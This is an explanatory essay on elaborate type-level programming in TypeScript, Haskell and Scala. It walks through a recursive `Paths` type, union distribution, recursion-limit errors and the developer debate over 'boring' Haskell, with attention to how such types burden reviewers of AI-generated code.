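# Elaborate type-level programming as a readability hazard in AI-generated code

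## How types came to contain programs

Type-level programming means writing types that compute other types, so that the type checker runs a small program before the real program runs. Haskell and Scala programmers have done this since the 2000s. TypeScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript with types, added support for it in the late 2010s and brought it to many more programmers. These types can catch mistakes that simpler ones miss, but they can also be the hardest lines in a file to read. This matters more now that language models write so much code for people to review.

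### What a checker does with a type

Plain JavaScript code doesn't specify which values a function can handle, and the only sure way to find out is to call it. A static type describes the values that a variable, field or function argument may hold. A type checker compares those descriptions with what the code does and reports mismatches without running it.

```ts
type User = { id: number; name: string; email?: string };

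function greet(user: User) {
  return "Hello, " + user.name;
}

greet({ id: 7, name: "Ada" });   // OK
greet({ id: 7 });                // error: no 'name'
```

The first line describes a record with a numeric id, a text name and, because of the question mark, an email that may be absent. At each use site, meaning each place where other code calls `greet`, the checker uses this description to test whether the argument has the right fields. Inside the function, it tests whether the code reads only fields that exist, so `user.location` would be an error. *The Basics*, the opening chapter of the TypeScript handbook, has an almost identical record and points out that JavaScript itself would raise no error there. Reading a missing field gives `undefined`, and the problem may not appear until a later line uses that value.

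The TypeScript compiler deletes types after checking them, so they never change what the program does when it runs. An elaborate type therefore adds no work at run time, but it can add work for the checker and for the people who read it.

### From a record to a program

`User` is about as plain as a type gets, since reading the names and fields is all the work there is. A union of named states is a little richer:

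```ts
type UserRequest =
  | { state: "loading" }
  | { state: "failed"; code: number }
  | { state: "success"; user: User };
```

The vertical bar means "or". A request is in one of three states, and only a successful one carries a user. An older page of TypeScript's handbook describes this as a common technique, in which the shared `state` field lets the checker narrow down the possibilities. The checker reports an error if the code uses `request.code` without first testing that the state is "failed". The type is longer than the record, but a newcomer could still list the possible values just by reading it.

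A generic type or function has type parameters, which stand for types that the caller supplies:

```ts
function first<T>(items: T[]): T | undefined {
  return items[0];
}
```

Given a list of users, `first` returns a user (or `undefined`, if the list is empty); given a list of numbers, it returns a number. The reader only has to substitute one type for `T`. A programmer could instead write `any`, the type that turns off checking for a value, and the function would accept the same lists. But the result would have no type the checker could use, as TypeScript's *Generics* shows with a similar function. Type parameters can also constrain one another. The same chapter defines a function that takes an object and a key, and requires the key to be one of that object's keys. When a caller asks for key "m" on an object whose keys are a, b, c and d, the checker reports an error. The function sets this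 requirement with the `keyof` operator, which turns a record type into the union of its field names.

With `keyof` in hand, a type can loop. A mapped type runs over the keys of another type and builds a new type from them:

```ts
type Flags<T> = { [K in keyof T]: boolean };
```

`Flags<User>` works out to `{ id: boolean; name: boolean; email?: boolean }`. TypeScript's *Mapped Types* has the same definition under another name and uses it to turn a list of an application's features into a list of on/off switches. The two types stay in sync, because any field added to `User` also appears in `Flags<User>`. But the definition shows neither the field names nor the question mark after `email`. TypeScript's *Advanced Types* explains that a loop over `keyof T` copies the "optional" and "read-only" marks of the original fields. A type is elaborate when a reader has to evaluate it, and not just read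 its name and fields, to know what it means. `Flags` is a very mild case.

The loop can also rename keys instead of just copying them. In another example from TypeScript's chapter on mapped types, `name`, `age` and `location` become functions called `getName`, `getAge` and `getLocation`. A further example works out which fields of a database record hold personal data that the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, may require someone to delete.

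Types can also branch. A conditional type picks one of two results depending on whether one type is assignable to another, that is, whether a value of the one would be acceptable where the code expects the other:

```ts
type ElementOf<T> = T extends (infer Item)[] ? Item : T;
```

To evaluate `ElementOf<User[]>`, the checker tests whether `User[]` is an array. It is, so `infer` names the element type `Item`. Here `Item` is `User`, so the result is `User`. For `ElementOf<number>`, the checker takes the branch after the colon and returns `number` unchanged, because `number` is not an array.

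TypeScript's *Conditional Types* makes the practical case for this feature with a function that returns one kind of label for a number and another for text. Without conditional types, the programmer writes three signatures: one for numbers, one for text, and one for values that could be either. If every combination needs its own signature, n kinds of argument need 2ⁿ − 1 signatures, so with three kinds a single conditional type replaces seven.

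Microsoft added mapped types to TypeScript in 2016 and conditional types in 2018. Together with generics, they form a small programming language in which type parameters act as variables, mapped types as loops and conditional types as branches. A type can also refer to itself, which allows recursion. O'Reilly's *Generics and Type-Level Programming*, a textbook chapter, notes that the type system is Turing complete, so it can in principle express any computation, and that people have built games in it. The chapter says the type system became this powerful because it had to describe JavaScript, which is a very permissive language. A common JavaScript function takes an object and a list of field names and returns the values of those fields. The result depends on which names the caller passes, and no plain record type can express that.

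Like other programs, programs written in types can break when the language changes. Some programmers had written types that compute the length of a string one character at a time. Older versions of the TypeScript compiler split an emoji into two halves, but version 7.0 keeps it whole, so such a type can compute a different length for the same text after the upgrade. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) lists this as a breaking change for type-level string manipulation, including some `Length` utilities.

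### The same idea in Haskell and Scala

Haskell's nearest relative of the conditional type is the type family, a function from types to types that the programmer defines by a list of equations:

```haskell
type family Elem c where
  Elem [a]        = a
  Elem ByteString = Word8
```

From these equations the checker computes that a list of `a` has elements of type `a`, and that a `ByteString`, a block of raw bytes, has 8-bit numbers as its elements. A library author can then write one function for many kinds of container and let the result type follow from the container. Haskell also has generalised algebraic data types, or GADTs, in which each way of building a value can fix the type parameter of the whole:

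```haskell
data Expr t where
  IntE  :: Int  -> Expr Int
  BoolE :: Bool -> Expr Bool
  If    :: Expr Bool -> Expr t -> Expr t -> Expr t
```

This describes the expressions of a tiny language. The condition of an `If` must be an `Expr Bool`, so the checker rejects an `If` that tests a number. In a branch that matches `IntE`, the checker treats `t` as `Int`, which lets one evaluation function return a number for numeric expressions and a truth value for the others. Haskell programmers have run into the same fragility as TypeScript programmers. In a forum thread titled *Type-level programming is still programming*, one commenter wrote that GHC, the main Haskell compiler, leaves the order of type-level evaluation unspecified, and that the order has varied between releases.

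Scala computes with types largely by search. A function can declare a parameter that callers may leave out, and the compiler then looks for a value of the right type to fill it. Scala 2 marks the candidates with the word `implicit`, Scala 3 with `given`:

```scala
given showList[A](using s: Show[A]): Show[List[A]] =
  items => items.map(s.show).mkString(", ")
```

This rule supplies a way to print a list of `A` if the compiler can find a way to print an `A`. For a list of lists of numbers, the compiler applies the rule twice and then looks for a way to print a number. Chains of such rules let the checker derive facts about types, much as a logic program derives conclusions from premises. Scala also has type members, which are named types defined inside another type. If a `Container` has a member `type Item`, a function can take a container `c` and return a `c.Item`, so the result type depends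 on the particular container. Programmers combine the two features by having the search find a value whose type member is the output of the computation. TypeScript's types are removed before the program runs, but Scala's search selects code that will run, so a reader who cannot follow the search does not know which code that is.

### Strict checkers and escape hatches

Programmers can configure how strict a type checker is. In TypeScript, the `strict` option turns on a group of checks at once, and the TypeScript handbook describes two of them as the biggest. `noImplicitAny` reports an error where the programmer has left out a type and the checker would fall back on `any` because it can't infer one. `strictNullChecks` reports an error where code uses a value that might be `null` or `undefined` without testing for that first. A strict checker, meaning one with checks like these turned on, would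 reject `user.email.length` in the example above because the email may be absent.

For most of TypeScript's history, projects had to opt in to `strict` type checking. Version 6.0 made it the default in March 2026. Microsoft explained in *Announcing TypeScript 6.0* (2026) that demand for stricter typing was growing and that most new projects wanted `strict` on. Version 7.0, released in July, kept the default and made the compiler roughly ten times faster, cutting a full build of the VS Code editor from 125.7 seconds to 10.6. Microsoft describes a typical working day in which the developer, "and more recently, perhaps an AI agent", runs the compiler and checks its output for errors. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs tools such as the type checker, and repeats until the task is done. The strict default gives such an agent more errors to clear, and the faster compiler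 makes it practical to check after every edit.

An error does not have to lead to a better type. TypeScript has several escape hatches, constructs that silence the checker without proving anything:

```ts
const a: any = loadUser();      // any
const b = loadUser() as User;   // type assertion
const n = b.email!.length;      // non-null assertion
// @ts-ignore                      (suppression comment)
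const id: string = b.id;
```

Every field of an `any` value is also `any`, so `any` spreads. A type assertion makes the compiler treat a value as whatever type the programmer names, and an exclamation mark asserts only that a value is not null. According to TypeScript's *Everyday Types*, the compiler removes assertions along with the other types, so nothing tests them at run time and a wrong one raises no error at the point where it is made. The compiler rejects some implausible assertions, such as treating the text "hello" as a number, but a programmer can get around this by asserting `any` first and then the desired type. Suppression comments apply to the line below them. Course notes from the University of Waterloo warn students that `@ts-ignore` silently hides type errors and makes code harder for other developers to understand. A stricter variant, `@ts-expect-error`, produces an error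 if the line has none to suppress. Exploring JS's *Tackling TypeScript* uses it to mark a line that should fail.

Suppose, then, that a function sets a field of a user by name, with the line `user[key] = value`, where `key` can be any text. A strict checker rejects the line, because an arbitrary piece of text may not name a field of `User`. Writing `(user as any)[key] = value` clears the error and leaves the possible bug in place. Separate functions called `setName` and `setEmail` clear it too, at the price of more lines, each of them obvious. Or the programmer can strengthen the type:

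```ts
function setField<K extends keyof User>(user: User, key: K, value: User[K]) {
  user[key] = value;
}
```

Now the checker verifies that the key exists and that the value suits that key. This is still readable with some practice. If the function should also accept a path into nested records, such as "address.city", the same approach needs a type that splits text at the dots and recurses, which most readers would find much harder to read. All of these versions pass the checker, so an agent cannot tell from a passing check alone which one a reviewer would prefer.

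### Writing an elaborate type and using one

A programmer can benefit from an elaborate type without writing one. `Partial<User>` is a user record in which every field is optional, which is useful for a function that accepts a few changes to an existing user. `Partial` is a mapped type, `{ [P in keyof T]?: T[P] }`, and comes with TypeScript's standard library, as do `Readonly`, `Pick` and `Record`. Someone who reads `Partial<User>` at a use site needs to know only what `Partial` means, and has to evaluate the loop only when reading the definition. Similarly, callers of the labelling function see the computed result, `NameLabel` or `IdLabel`, in their editor and don't need to look at the conditional type that produced it.

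This difference affects what a reviewer has to check in a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. If a model writes `Partial<User>`, the reviewer can rely on a definition that many projects already use. If the model defines its own variant, such as one that reaches into nested records, the reviewer has to check that new definition as well as the code that depends on it. The difference also affects any count of elaborate types, because a repository full of `Partial` and `Record` may not contain a single one that its own contributors wrote.

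Such types are a readability hazard only if they can become illegible to competent programmers, and the teaching material is divided on this. TypeScript's *Creating Types from Types* says that combining type operators expresses complex operations "in a succinct, maintainable way". O'Reilly's *Type Operations*, a chapter of the textbook *Learning TypeScript*, advises against using most of these techniques very often, because they are difficult to read when overused. O'Reilly's *Conditional Types*, from the *TypeScript Cookbook*, warns of "crafting types that are too hard to read". The two warnings carry some weight because both books go on to teach the techniques, but neither chapter includes measurements.

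A second question is whether models write illegible types when they must pass a strict checker to finish a task, or use `any` instead. If they seldom wrote such types, illegibility would matter little for AI-generated code. The last question is at what point a stronger type stops helping the person who reviews the code. The first two answers may not settle this, because a type that is hard to read can still save a reviewer from checking every use site by hand, and one that is easy to read can rule out a mistake that nobody was going to make.

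## Why a type-level program is hard to read

Any code can confuse a reviewer, so a case against elaborate types has to rest on something that ordinary functions don't share. The type for dotted paths such as "address.city" makes a good test, because it is short and useful, and programmers do write it:

```ts
type Paths<T> = T extends object
  ? { [K in keyof T & string]: K | `${K}.${Paths<T[K]>}` }[keyof T & string]
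  : never;
```

`Paths<T>` should produce every path through a record of type `T`. A function that looks up values by path can then declare its argument as `Paths<Order>`, and the type checker will reject a misspelt path wherever the function is called.

### Evaluating it by hand

The loop runs over `keyof T & string`, the field names that are text (JavaScript also has symbol keys, and TypeScript counts an array's positions as numbers). The backquotes join pieces of text into a new text type. When the pieces are unions, the result contains every combination, according to the release notes for TypeScript 4.1, which introduced this feature. For example, three vertical positions and three horizontal ones, joined by a dash, make nine strings. The square brackets after the closing brace look up several fields at once in the record that the loop has just built, which discards the keys and gives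 the union of the fields' types.

The reader also has to know about `never`, the type with no values. TypeScript treats it as a union with no members. Joining text to `never` leaves no combinations, so the result is `never` again, and adding `never` to another union changes nothing. With these rules, a small record works out as follows:

```
type Order = { id: number; user: { name: string } }

Paths<Order>
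  = { id:   "id"   | `id.${Paths<number>}`;
      user: "user" | `user.${Paths<{ name: string }>}` }["id" | "user"]

Paths<number> = never                  (a number is not an object)

Paths<{ name: string }>
  = { name: "name" | `name.${Paths<string>}` }["name"]
  = "name"                             (Paths<string> is never)

Paths<Order>
  = { id: "id"; user: "user" | "user.name" }["id" | "user"]
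  = "id" | "user" | "user.name"
```

The result is what the author wanted, but reaching it took four evaluations of `Paths` for three fields, and the reader had to remember a half-built record while working out what went inside it.

### One more field

Suppose that orders now also carry a list of tags, `tags: string[]`. An array is an object in JavaScript, so `string[] extends object` holds and the loop runs over the array's own keys. Those include `length` and all the array methods. The methods are objects too, but a plain function type has no keys of its own, so the recursion stops there. The result is now

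```
"id" | "user" | "user.name" | "tags" | "tags.length" | "tags.push" | "tags.pop" | ...
```

with more than thirty entries for `tags` alone under a recent version of the standard library. The path to the first tag, "tags.0", is missing. TypeScript lists an array's positions under the key type `number`, and `& string` removes it. The checker therefore accepts "tags.push" and rejects "tags.0".

A reviewer would easily miss this, because the pull request adds only one line, `tags: string[]`, to the file that describes orders, and `Paths` may be unchanged in another file. The new field causes no error in code that already compiled, so an agent that reruns the type checker sees no errors either.

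The fix makes the type longer. A similar type in a bug report by seansfkelley, *4.6.2 regression*, tests whether each field is an array and, if so, continues with the type of its elements. This removes "tags.push" but adds another conditional inside the loop. A `Date` field would still produce paths such as "created.getTime", because dates are objects with methods and the type has no special case for them. For a list of users, the type produces "users.name", with no array index, which may not be what the lookup function expects.

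### Unions and the brackets that change them

`Paths` depends on another rule that its definition does not spell out. When a conditional type tests a bare type parameter and receives a union, the checker applies the conditional to each member separately and joins the results. This is distribution. The standard example comes from TypeScript's handbook:

```ts
type ToArray<T> = T extends any ? T[] : never;
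type A = ToArray<string | number>;      // string[] | number[]

type ToArrayWhole<T> = [T] extends [any] ? T[] : never;
type B = ToArrayWhole<string | number>; // (string | number)[]
```

`A` describes a list that is all text or all numbers, while `B` also accepts a mixed list such as `["a", 1]`. The test `T extends any` always succeeds and is there only to trigger distribution. The square brackets wrap each side in a one-element list type, so the parameter is no longer bare and the checker treats the union as a whole. A reader who doesn't know the convention could delete the test or the brackets as clutter.

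Distribution helps `Paths` handle optional fields. If `user` becomes optional, its type under a strict checker is `{ name: string } | undefined`. Distribution tests the two members separately, so `Paths` still includes "user.name". With `[T] extends [object]` instead, the union as a whole would fail the test because `undefined` is not an object, and `Paths` would omit "user.name". But if a field `contact` holds either `{ email: string }` or `{ phone: string }`, distribution admits both "contact.email" and "contact.phone", although any given order has only one of them.

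Distribution also makes it unreliable to read a definition in the most natural way, by substituting the arguments and simplifying. In ordinary code, replacing a call to a pure function with its body doesn't change the result, but with a distributive conditional type it can. TypeScript's built-in `Exclude<T, U>`, which removes members from a union, is defined as `T extends U ? never : T`. `Exclude<"id" | "user", "user">` gives `"id"`. But if a reader copies out the body with the arguments filled in, the test becomes `"id" | "user" extends "user"`. With no type parameter left to distribute over, the test fails and the result is `"id" | "user"`. A programmer named Price ran into the extreme case with the handbook's own `ToArray` type. `ToArray<never>` gives `never`, because there are no members to apply the conditional to, but the same body written inline gives `never[]`.

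### What a reader of ordinary code can fall back on

A programmer who can't understand code by reading it can usually step through it in a debugger and look at the variables. TypeScript has no such debugger for types. Gel's *An approach to optimizing TypeScript type checking performance* describes the same problem with types that are slow to check, where the usual debugging approaches don't apply because the work happens inside the compiler and the editor's language server. Researchers have built debuggers for type errors in other languages and tested them with users, but a TypeScript reviewer's normal tools don't include one.

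Types have no print statement, and the substitutes are laborious. 2ality's *The unexpected way in which conditional types constrain type variables in TypeScript* (2025) examines an equality test, only a few lines long, that gives both true and false when it compares the union `'a' | 'b'` with itself. To trace the result, the author, an expert, rewrites the type so that each branch returns a tuple holding a label and the current values of both parameters. This produces four tuples, two of which contain an unexpected `never`. Because the evaluation itself is hidden, the author then has to propose explanations and test them against the output, which rules out the first one.

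Types also mostly lack a way to name intermediate results. A function can store a partial result in a named variable, but a type alias has no body for one. Effective TypeScript's *Generic Tips Part 3* compares workarounds using a web-server library in which one signature repeats the same response type three times. A separate helper type shortens the signature but has to repeat the constraints on its parameters. An extra type parameter with a default value acts as a local name, but callers may think they have to supply it. The post calls the extra parameter "gross" and says that none of the options are perfect. Programmers also write `X extends infer Name ? ... : never`, which assigns a local name but looks like a test.

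Evaluation order can also make type-level programs hard to read. In ordinary code, readers rely on an `if` to run only the branch it chooses, but readers of Haskell types can't always do so. In the forum thread *Type-level programming is still programming*, a commenter says that GHC leaves the order unspecified, with the qualifier "last I checked". The thread also includes a suggestion that some laziness in types, where the compiler evaluates an argument only when a match needs it, could have solved the problem under discussion. Another commenter jokes about an `If` with exponential complexity. Evaluation order seldom changes what a type means, since types have no side effects, but it can decide whether the compiler finishes.

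### Recursion limits and error TS2589

TypeScript's type system has been Turing complete since at least 2017, when a programmer demonstrated it in version 2.2 with a type that tests whether a number is prime. The demonstration represented each number as a record containing the previous number and used these records to build addition, multiplication and remainders. Conditional types did not exist yet, so it branched by looking up a field called "true" or "false". Because the type system is Turing complete, no general method can decide whether evaluating a type will finish, and the compiler has to stop at some point. It then reports error TS2589, "Type instantiation is excessively deep and possibly infinite", where instantiation means working out a generic type for particular arguments.

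The limit depends on the form of the recursion. The release notes for TypeScript 4.5 give the example of a type that removes leading spaces from text one at a time, which used to fail on fifty spaces. LogRocket reports that version 4.5 raised the depth limit from 50 to 100. The same version allowed far more steps for tail recursion, where the recursive call is the whole result of a branch, so the compiler has nothing left to do afterwards. For current versions, *How `tsc` Crashes With 14 Lines of Recursive Types* (Anhaia) gives limits of about 1,000 steps for tail recursion and between 50 and 100 for other kinds. It finds the 1,000 limit unchanged in TypeScript 6 and in the Go code behind version 7, as one would expect, since Microsoft kept the compiler's structure and logic when porting it to Go. The compiler also caps total work. *Regression with TS 5. Type instantiation is excessively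 deep and possibly infinite.ts(2589)* (garronej, 2023), a bug report on TypeScript 5.0.2, cites the compiler's test for five million instantiations.

`Paths` gets the lower recursion limit because it joins each recursive result to other text and puts it in a union. The 4.5 notes show how to convert a similar but simpler type by adding a helper type with an extra parameter that accumulates the result, so that nothing more is done to the result of the recursive call. The converted version handles longer inputs, but it has two definitions instead of one and a parameter needed only to avoid the compiler's lower limit. The 4.1 notes recommend using recursive types in general "responsibly and sparingly", and say it is better to avoid them altogether than to write one that fails on realistic inputs.

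Anhaia's own example shows how easily an author can misread such a type. It defines `Nested<D>`, a record whose `next` field has the type `Nested<Build<D>["length"]>`, and describes `Nested<60>` as an object sixty levels deep. But `Build<60>` makes a list type with sixty entries, so its length is 60. Nothing subtracts one, so the `next` field of `Nested<60>` is `Nested<60>` again, and the record never ends. The example can still set off the error, but not for the reason given. If this were an ordinary function, one print statement would have exposed the mistake by showing 60 at every level. Anhaia has written a book about TypeScript's type system, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the mistake.

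The error often appears far from its cause. Anhaia describes programmers who never wrote a recursive type but combined three libraries that use them: tRPC for calls to a server, Drizzle for databases and Zod for validating data. The checker reports the error at the call, while the recursion is inside the libraries. According to the TypeScript 5.9 release notes, libraries like Zod and tRPC could run into depth errors, and the compiler now caches more intermediate results to avoid them.

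The behaviour at the limit also varies between versions. Seansfkelley's path type worked in TypeScript 4.5.5 and failed with the depth error in 4.6.2. According to *Regression* (2026), a bug report from January, another recursive type produces TS2589 in 5.7.3 and 5.8.3 and crashes the compiler in 5.9.3. In June, TypeScript's lead architect, Anders Hejlsberg, proposed a fix to the Go version that puts the responsible code under the recursion limiter (ahejlsberg, 2026, *Fix stack overflow crash in base constraint resolution*). So even a reader who evaluates a type correctly can't be sure that the compiler will finish evaluating it.

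### Error messages and what the editor displays

A computed type can produce a very good error message. If a function accepts the nine alignment strings and someone passes "top-middel", the compiler quotes the misspelt string and lists the nine valid ones. `Paths<Order>` would produce an equally good message for the original three paths. Messages get much worse when the checker can't reduce a type to a plain list and prints the conditional type instead.

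In April, for example, an automated test of the compiler change proposed in *Improve tracking of deeply nested object types* (ahejlsberg, 2026) reported a new error in Effect, a TypeScript library. The error was that one function type is not assignable to another. The message prints both types but cuts each off partway through. Each contains conditionals nested inside conditionals, with a mapped type among them. The printed parts differ only in spelling. For instance, one has `ReadonlyArray<infer U>` where the other has `readonly (infer U)[]`, which means the same thing. If the types really differ, they do so in the missing part. The library's code was not at fault, since the error appeared only with the modified compiler. A reader of the message could have worked all this out only by comparing the two types piece by piece.

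Editors have a related problem. When a programmer points at a variable, the editor shows its type, but often as an expression that it has not evaluated. Effective TypeScript's *The display of types*, a post by Dan Vanderkam, has a function that picks one channel from a colour record. The editor displays the result as `Pick<Color, "r">`, and the reader has to know what `Pick` does and look up `Color`. Vanderkam's remedy is one more type:

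```ts
type Resolve<T> = T extends Function ? T : { [K in keyof T]: T[K] };
```

If the function returns `Resolve<Pick<Color, Chan>>`, the editor shows `{ r: number; }`. Both branches of `Resolve` return the type they were given, so it changes only how the type is displayed. Vanderkam writes that it works "for whatever reason", and notes that it doesn't work without the apparently useless condition. When a function returns a complete `Comment` record, `Resolve` replaces that familiar name with a list of all its fields, so Vanderkam adds another conditional type to restore the name. The post recommends writing tests for how types display, because Microsoft can change the display at any time, as it did for `keyof` in TypeScript 4.2. A library that does this contains type-level code written only to make other type-level code readable, and a reviewer has to read that code too.

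Microsoft has improved the editor since then. Version 5.9 includes a preview of tooltips with a plus button that expands a type one level at a time, which reduces the need for `Resolve`. It also makes tooltips longer by default, and Microsoft acknowledges in the release notes that the old cut-off often left out the most important information. Neither change helps a reviewer who reads a pull request as plain text on a web page.

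### The same logic at run time

Someone could object that none of this is about types. Listing every path through a nested record takes recursion, a loop and a branch in any language, and a function that did it might be just as hard to follow. Here is that function:

```ts
function paths(value: unknown): string[] {
  if (typeof value !== "object" || value === null) return [];
  const result: string[] = [];
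  for (const [key, child] of Object.entries(value)) {
    result.push(key);
    for (const rest of paths(child)) {
      result.push(`${key}.${rest}`);
    }
  }
  return result;
}
```

The objection is right about the algorithm. The `if` corresponds to `T extends object`, the outer loop corresponds to the mapped type, and the recursive call is the same. The function is about twice as long, mostly because it spells out work that the type leaves implicit. The function uses an inner loop to join `key` to each remaining path, whereas the type relies on the rule about text and unions. The function also collects the results in a variable called `result`, whereas the type builds a record and looks up all its fields at once.

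The function can go wrong too. In JavaScript `typeof null` is "object", so without the second test in the `if` line, the function would fail on the first `null` field. The error would come with a message and a line number, and the programmer could pause execution there and see the `null`. Given an order with two tags, the function returns "tags", "tags.0" and "tags.1". The author may not have wanted all three, but anyone who prints the result will see them.

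A reader of `Paths` can do something similar by writing `type Test = Paths<Order>` and hovering over `Test` in an editor, which shows the final union. That would reveal "tags.push" to someone who thought to try a record with an array. The reader still can't see the intermediate steps, which they need when the result is wrong or is error TS2589.

Some of the difference comes from the task itself. The function handles one value at a time, so an order's contact is either an email address or a phone number, and distribution never comes up. The type has to cover every value an order could have. For example, a product category may have a parent category, which may have its own parent. The function follows the parents that exist and stops at the top. The type must include "parent", "parent.parent" and so on without end, so the checker stops with an error, a problem that better notation would not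 fix.

The function can't replace the type, however. `Paths` lets the checker reject "user.nmae" at every use site before anything runs, while `paths` can only list what is in a record that already exists. The simpler alternative to the type is usually to declare the argument as `string` and have the lookup fail with a clear message, which gives up the early check. The 4.1 release notes suggest something similar for very large sets of strings, describing plain `string` as "much simpler to comprehend". When the code knows the path in advance, the programmer can write `order.user.name`, which the checker verifies without any special type.

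Path strings are most useful when the path arrives as data, as in a form library that connects an input box to "user.name". Such a library needs run-time code to follow the path even if it also uses `Paths`. The type adds a second description of which paths exist, written in a different language, and the two can differ, as `paths` and `Paths` do on "tags.0" and "tags.push". An ordinary test can check the function, and an assertion about types can check the type, but neither checks that the two match.

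## What developers say for and against elaborate types

Programmers were arguing about elaborate types well before language models wrote much code, and the longest of these arguments was among people who use Haskell at work. Researchers try out new type-system ideas in GHC, Haskell's main compiler, so Haskell has more type-level features than most languages. A team that picks it for a web service has to decide how many of those features to use.

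### The case for boring code

Michael Snoyman, then vice president of engineering at the consultancy FP Complete, wrote the *Boring Haskell Manifesto* in 2018 and posted it in 2019. Snoyman claims that for many projects a simple, well-defined subset of Haskell delivers most of what a company wants from the language, at little or no extra risk. Snoyman proposes choosing features for the subset by their "power-to-weight ratio", which compares benefits such as fewer production bugs and easier maintenance with burdens such as the learning curve, continuing mental effort and slower compilation. Snoyman's example of a feature with a very good ratio is the sum type, Haskell's version of a union of named states like `UserRequest`, because most people understand it almost immediately and it solves common problems.

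FP Complete also recommends an 80% rule: use whatever delivers 80% of the value and don't chase the last 20%. That rule would allow `UserRequest` but probably exclude `Paths`, because a lookup that takes a plain `string` already provides most of the value. But the rule gives no way to measure value, so people who accept it can still disagree about a given feature. Advocates of a simpler Haskell also differed widely on which features to use. One recommended set included type families, while another programmer rejected both type families and GADTs.

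A related initiative, Simple Haskell, focused more on the team. Its supporters said that fancy code usually takes longer to understand and leaves fewer people able to contribute. They also advised more caution with features whose complexity would spread further through the codebase. Kazak (2021), in *Why exactly I want Boring Haskell to happen*, went furthest and proposed two separate languages, eventually with a forked compiler.

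The critics' argument has three premises:

- A team reads the code, including people who join it later.
- Elaborate types take longer to read than plain ones.
- The errors they prevent are often rare, or a test or a simpler type would catch them cheaply.

If all three hold, an elaborate type makes extra work for the team every time someone has to read it and brings little benefit. The premise about errors is the least obvious, and it appears most plainly in *My Thoughts on Haskell in 2020*, an essay by Marco Sampellegrini that 박준규 posted in translation. Sampellegrini thinks the big gain comes from moving to Haskell at all, and that fancy types add only a little more confidence. A programmer can spend four hours looking for a beautiful solution in the types, or ten minutes on a dull one and then write some tests. Sampellegrini would give up some type safety for a codebase that doesn't require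 a PhD.

In *The types got you*, Karpov (2019) doubts that programmers know how many errors their types prevent. Karpov was a consultant at Tweag, where many of the previous year's projects had suffered badly from "entirely incidental complexity", meaning complexity that the problem itself didn't require. According to Karpov, plenty of people can get fancy code to compile, but few can predict whether it will be worth the effort. Karpov asks, "Are you actually catching more bugs at the compile time", or do you only think so? The question is fair because an error message feels like a caught bug even when the first run of the program would have exposed the same mistake. It also applies to coding agents, which can easily test whether fancy code compiles but not whether it is worth the effort.

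Matt Parsons (2023) argues in *Production Haskell* that all the code that uses a complicated piece of code has to deal with its complexity, so two complications multiply, while their benefits usually just add up. "Multiply" is a figure of speech here, since Parsons gives no numbers. As a small example, the `Paths` type and the `tags` field are each fine alone, but together they make the checker accept "tags.push". Parsons also points out that safety features exist to forbid invalid programs, so they can get in the way when new requirements change which programs count as invalid. Parsons makes an exception for complexity that the author has carefully hidden, and much of the case for elaborate types depends on that exception.

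### Whether simple types make simple programs

Defenders of the full language attack the premise that elaborate types take longer to read. In their view, a restricted language makes the types shorter and the rest of the program longer, with more repetition and more code for cases that can't happen. The small expression language from earlier shows what they mean. Without GADTs, its author needs one plain type for expressions and another for results:

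```haskell
data Expr  = IntE Int | BoolE Bool | If Expr Expr Expr
data Value = IntV Int | BoolV Bool

eval :: Expr -> Value
eval (IntE n)   = IntV n
eval (BoolE b)  = BoolV b
eval (If c t e) = case eval c of
  BoolV True  -> eval t
  BoolV False -> eval e
  IntV _      -> error "condition is not a truth value"
```

The last line handles a case that the author hopes will never occur, and a reader has to work out whether it can. The GADT version of `Expr` rules that case out, and the evaluator shrinks to this:

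```haskell
eval :: Expr t -> t
eval (IntE n)   = n
eval (BoolE b)  = b
eval (If c t e) = if eval c then eval t else eval e
```

This function is clearly easier to read, although the reader first has to understand the definition of `Expr`. But the GADT requires extra code elsewhere in the program. Whether a piece of text contains a number or a truth value isn't known until it is parsed, so the parser's author has to wrap the result to hide the type parameter, then write code that checks each part and recovers it. The GADT therefore helps in a program that mostly evaluates expressions, but may not in one that mostly parses them. The defenders are right that a reader's effort depends on the whole program, but that doesn't mean the elaborate version takes less effort in general.

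Haskell programmers made a similar point in an archived chat, *Simple Haskell == Worse is better?*. The participant who started the chat thought that advocates of simple Haskell keep implementations simple at the expense of interfaces. One example was writing JSON conversions by hand for every type instead of using a library that derives them. Torsten Schmits replied that simplicity depends on the user, and that "simple" might just mean "common" or "familiar".

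If Schmits is right, reading time depends on the readers as much as on the type, and training can reduce it. Serokell's *From Scientific Computing to Type-Safe Finance* (2026) is an interview with Laurent René de Cotret, who chairs the Haskell Foundation and works at Bitnomial, a company that runs a financial exchange. De Cotret doesn't believe that any concept is too difficult to understand, and thinks it is the expert's job to make learning easy. De Cotret wrote a series of tutorials for colleagues that rebuild parts of a type-heavy library. This approach works for a team that stays together but helps less when a company has to hire quickly, which was part of the critics' worry.

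### What types provide besides caught errors

The library that de Cotret rebuilt is servant, which appears on both sides of the dispute. With servant, a programmer describes a web API, the set of requests that a server accepts, as a type:

```haskell
type UserAPI = "users" :> Capture "id" Int :> Get '[JSON] User
```

The type describes a request such as `GET /users/7`, where 7 is a number called `id` and the response is a user in JSON format. The compiler can check from this one line that the server's code takes a number and returns a user. Companion libraries can generate documentation and client code in other languages from it. Fithian's *Fancy Haskell* defends servant on these grounds, and says getting the same results in a more beginner-friendly framework would take a lot of manual work.

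Fithian's point weakens the premise about errors, because counting prevented errors leaves out a type's other uses. If the team would otherwise write the documentation and clients by hand, the type replaces that work and keeps both consistent with the server. The benefit depends on whether anyone needs them. Sampellegrini advises against recommending servant to beginners and suggests they start with Scotty, a simpler library, and leave type-safe routing for later.

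In the essay, Fithian also concedes much to the critics, calling confusing type-level compilation errors "a massive headache" and admitting that fancy code, together with a shortage of junior programmers, puts newcomers off. Fithian fully accepts that a team reads the code, and asks engineers to write for future colleagues who haven't yet learned Haskell.

Others use the premise about teams to argue for elaborate types. *Haskell in the Large* (2015), slides from a talk about a big in-house Haskell system, says that maintenance gets more expensive as people forget how a system works, and that no one remembers how all the parts fit together. It also says that large, very strongly typed codebases "don't rot". De Cotret makes the same argument from experience. Someone working alone can keep a program's rules in their head, but a team can't, so de Cotret tries to put as much of that context as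 possible into types. A reviewer who has never seen a function can then at least rely on what the checker enforces. This is a good argument for writing rules down in types, but it's less clear that the types have to be elaborate, since `UserRequest` also records a rule that someone might forget.

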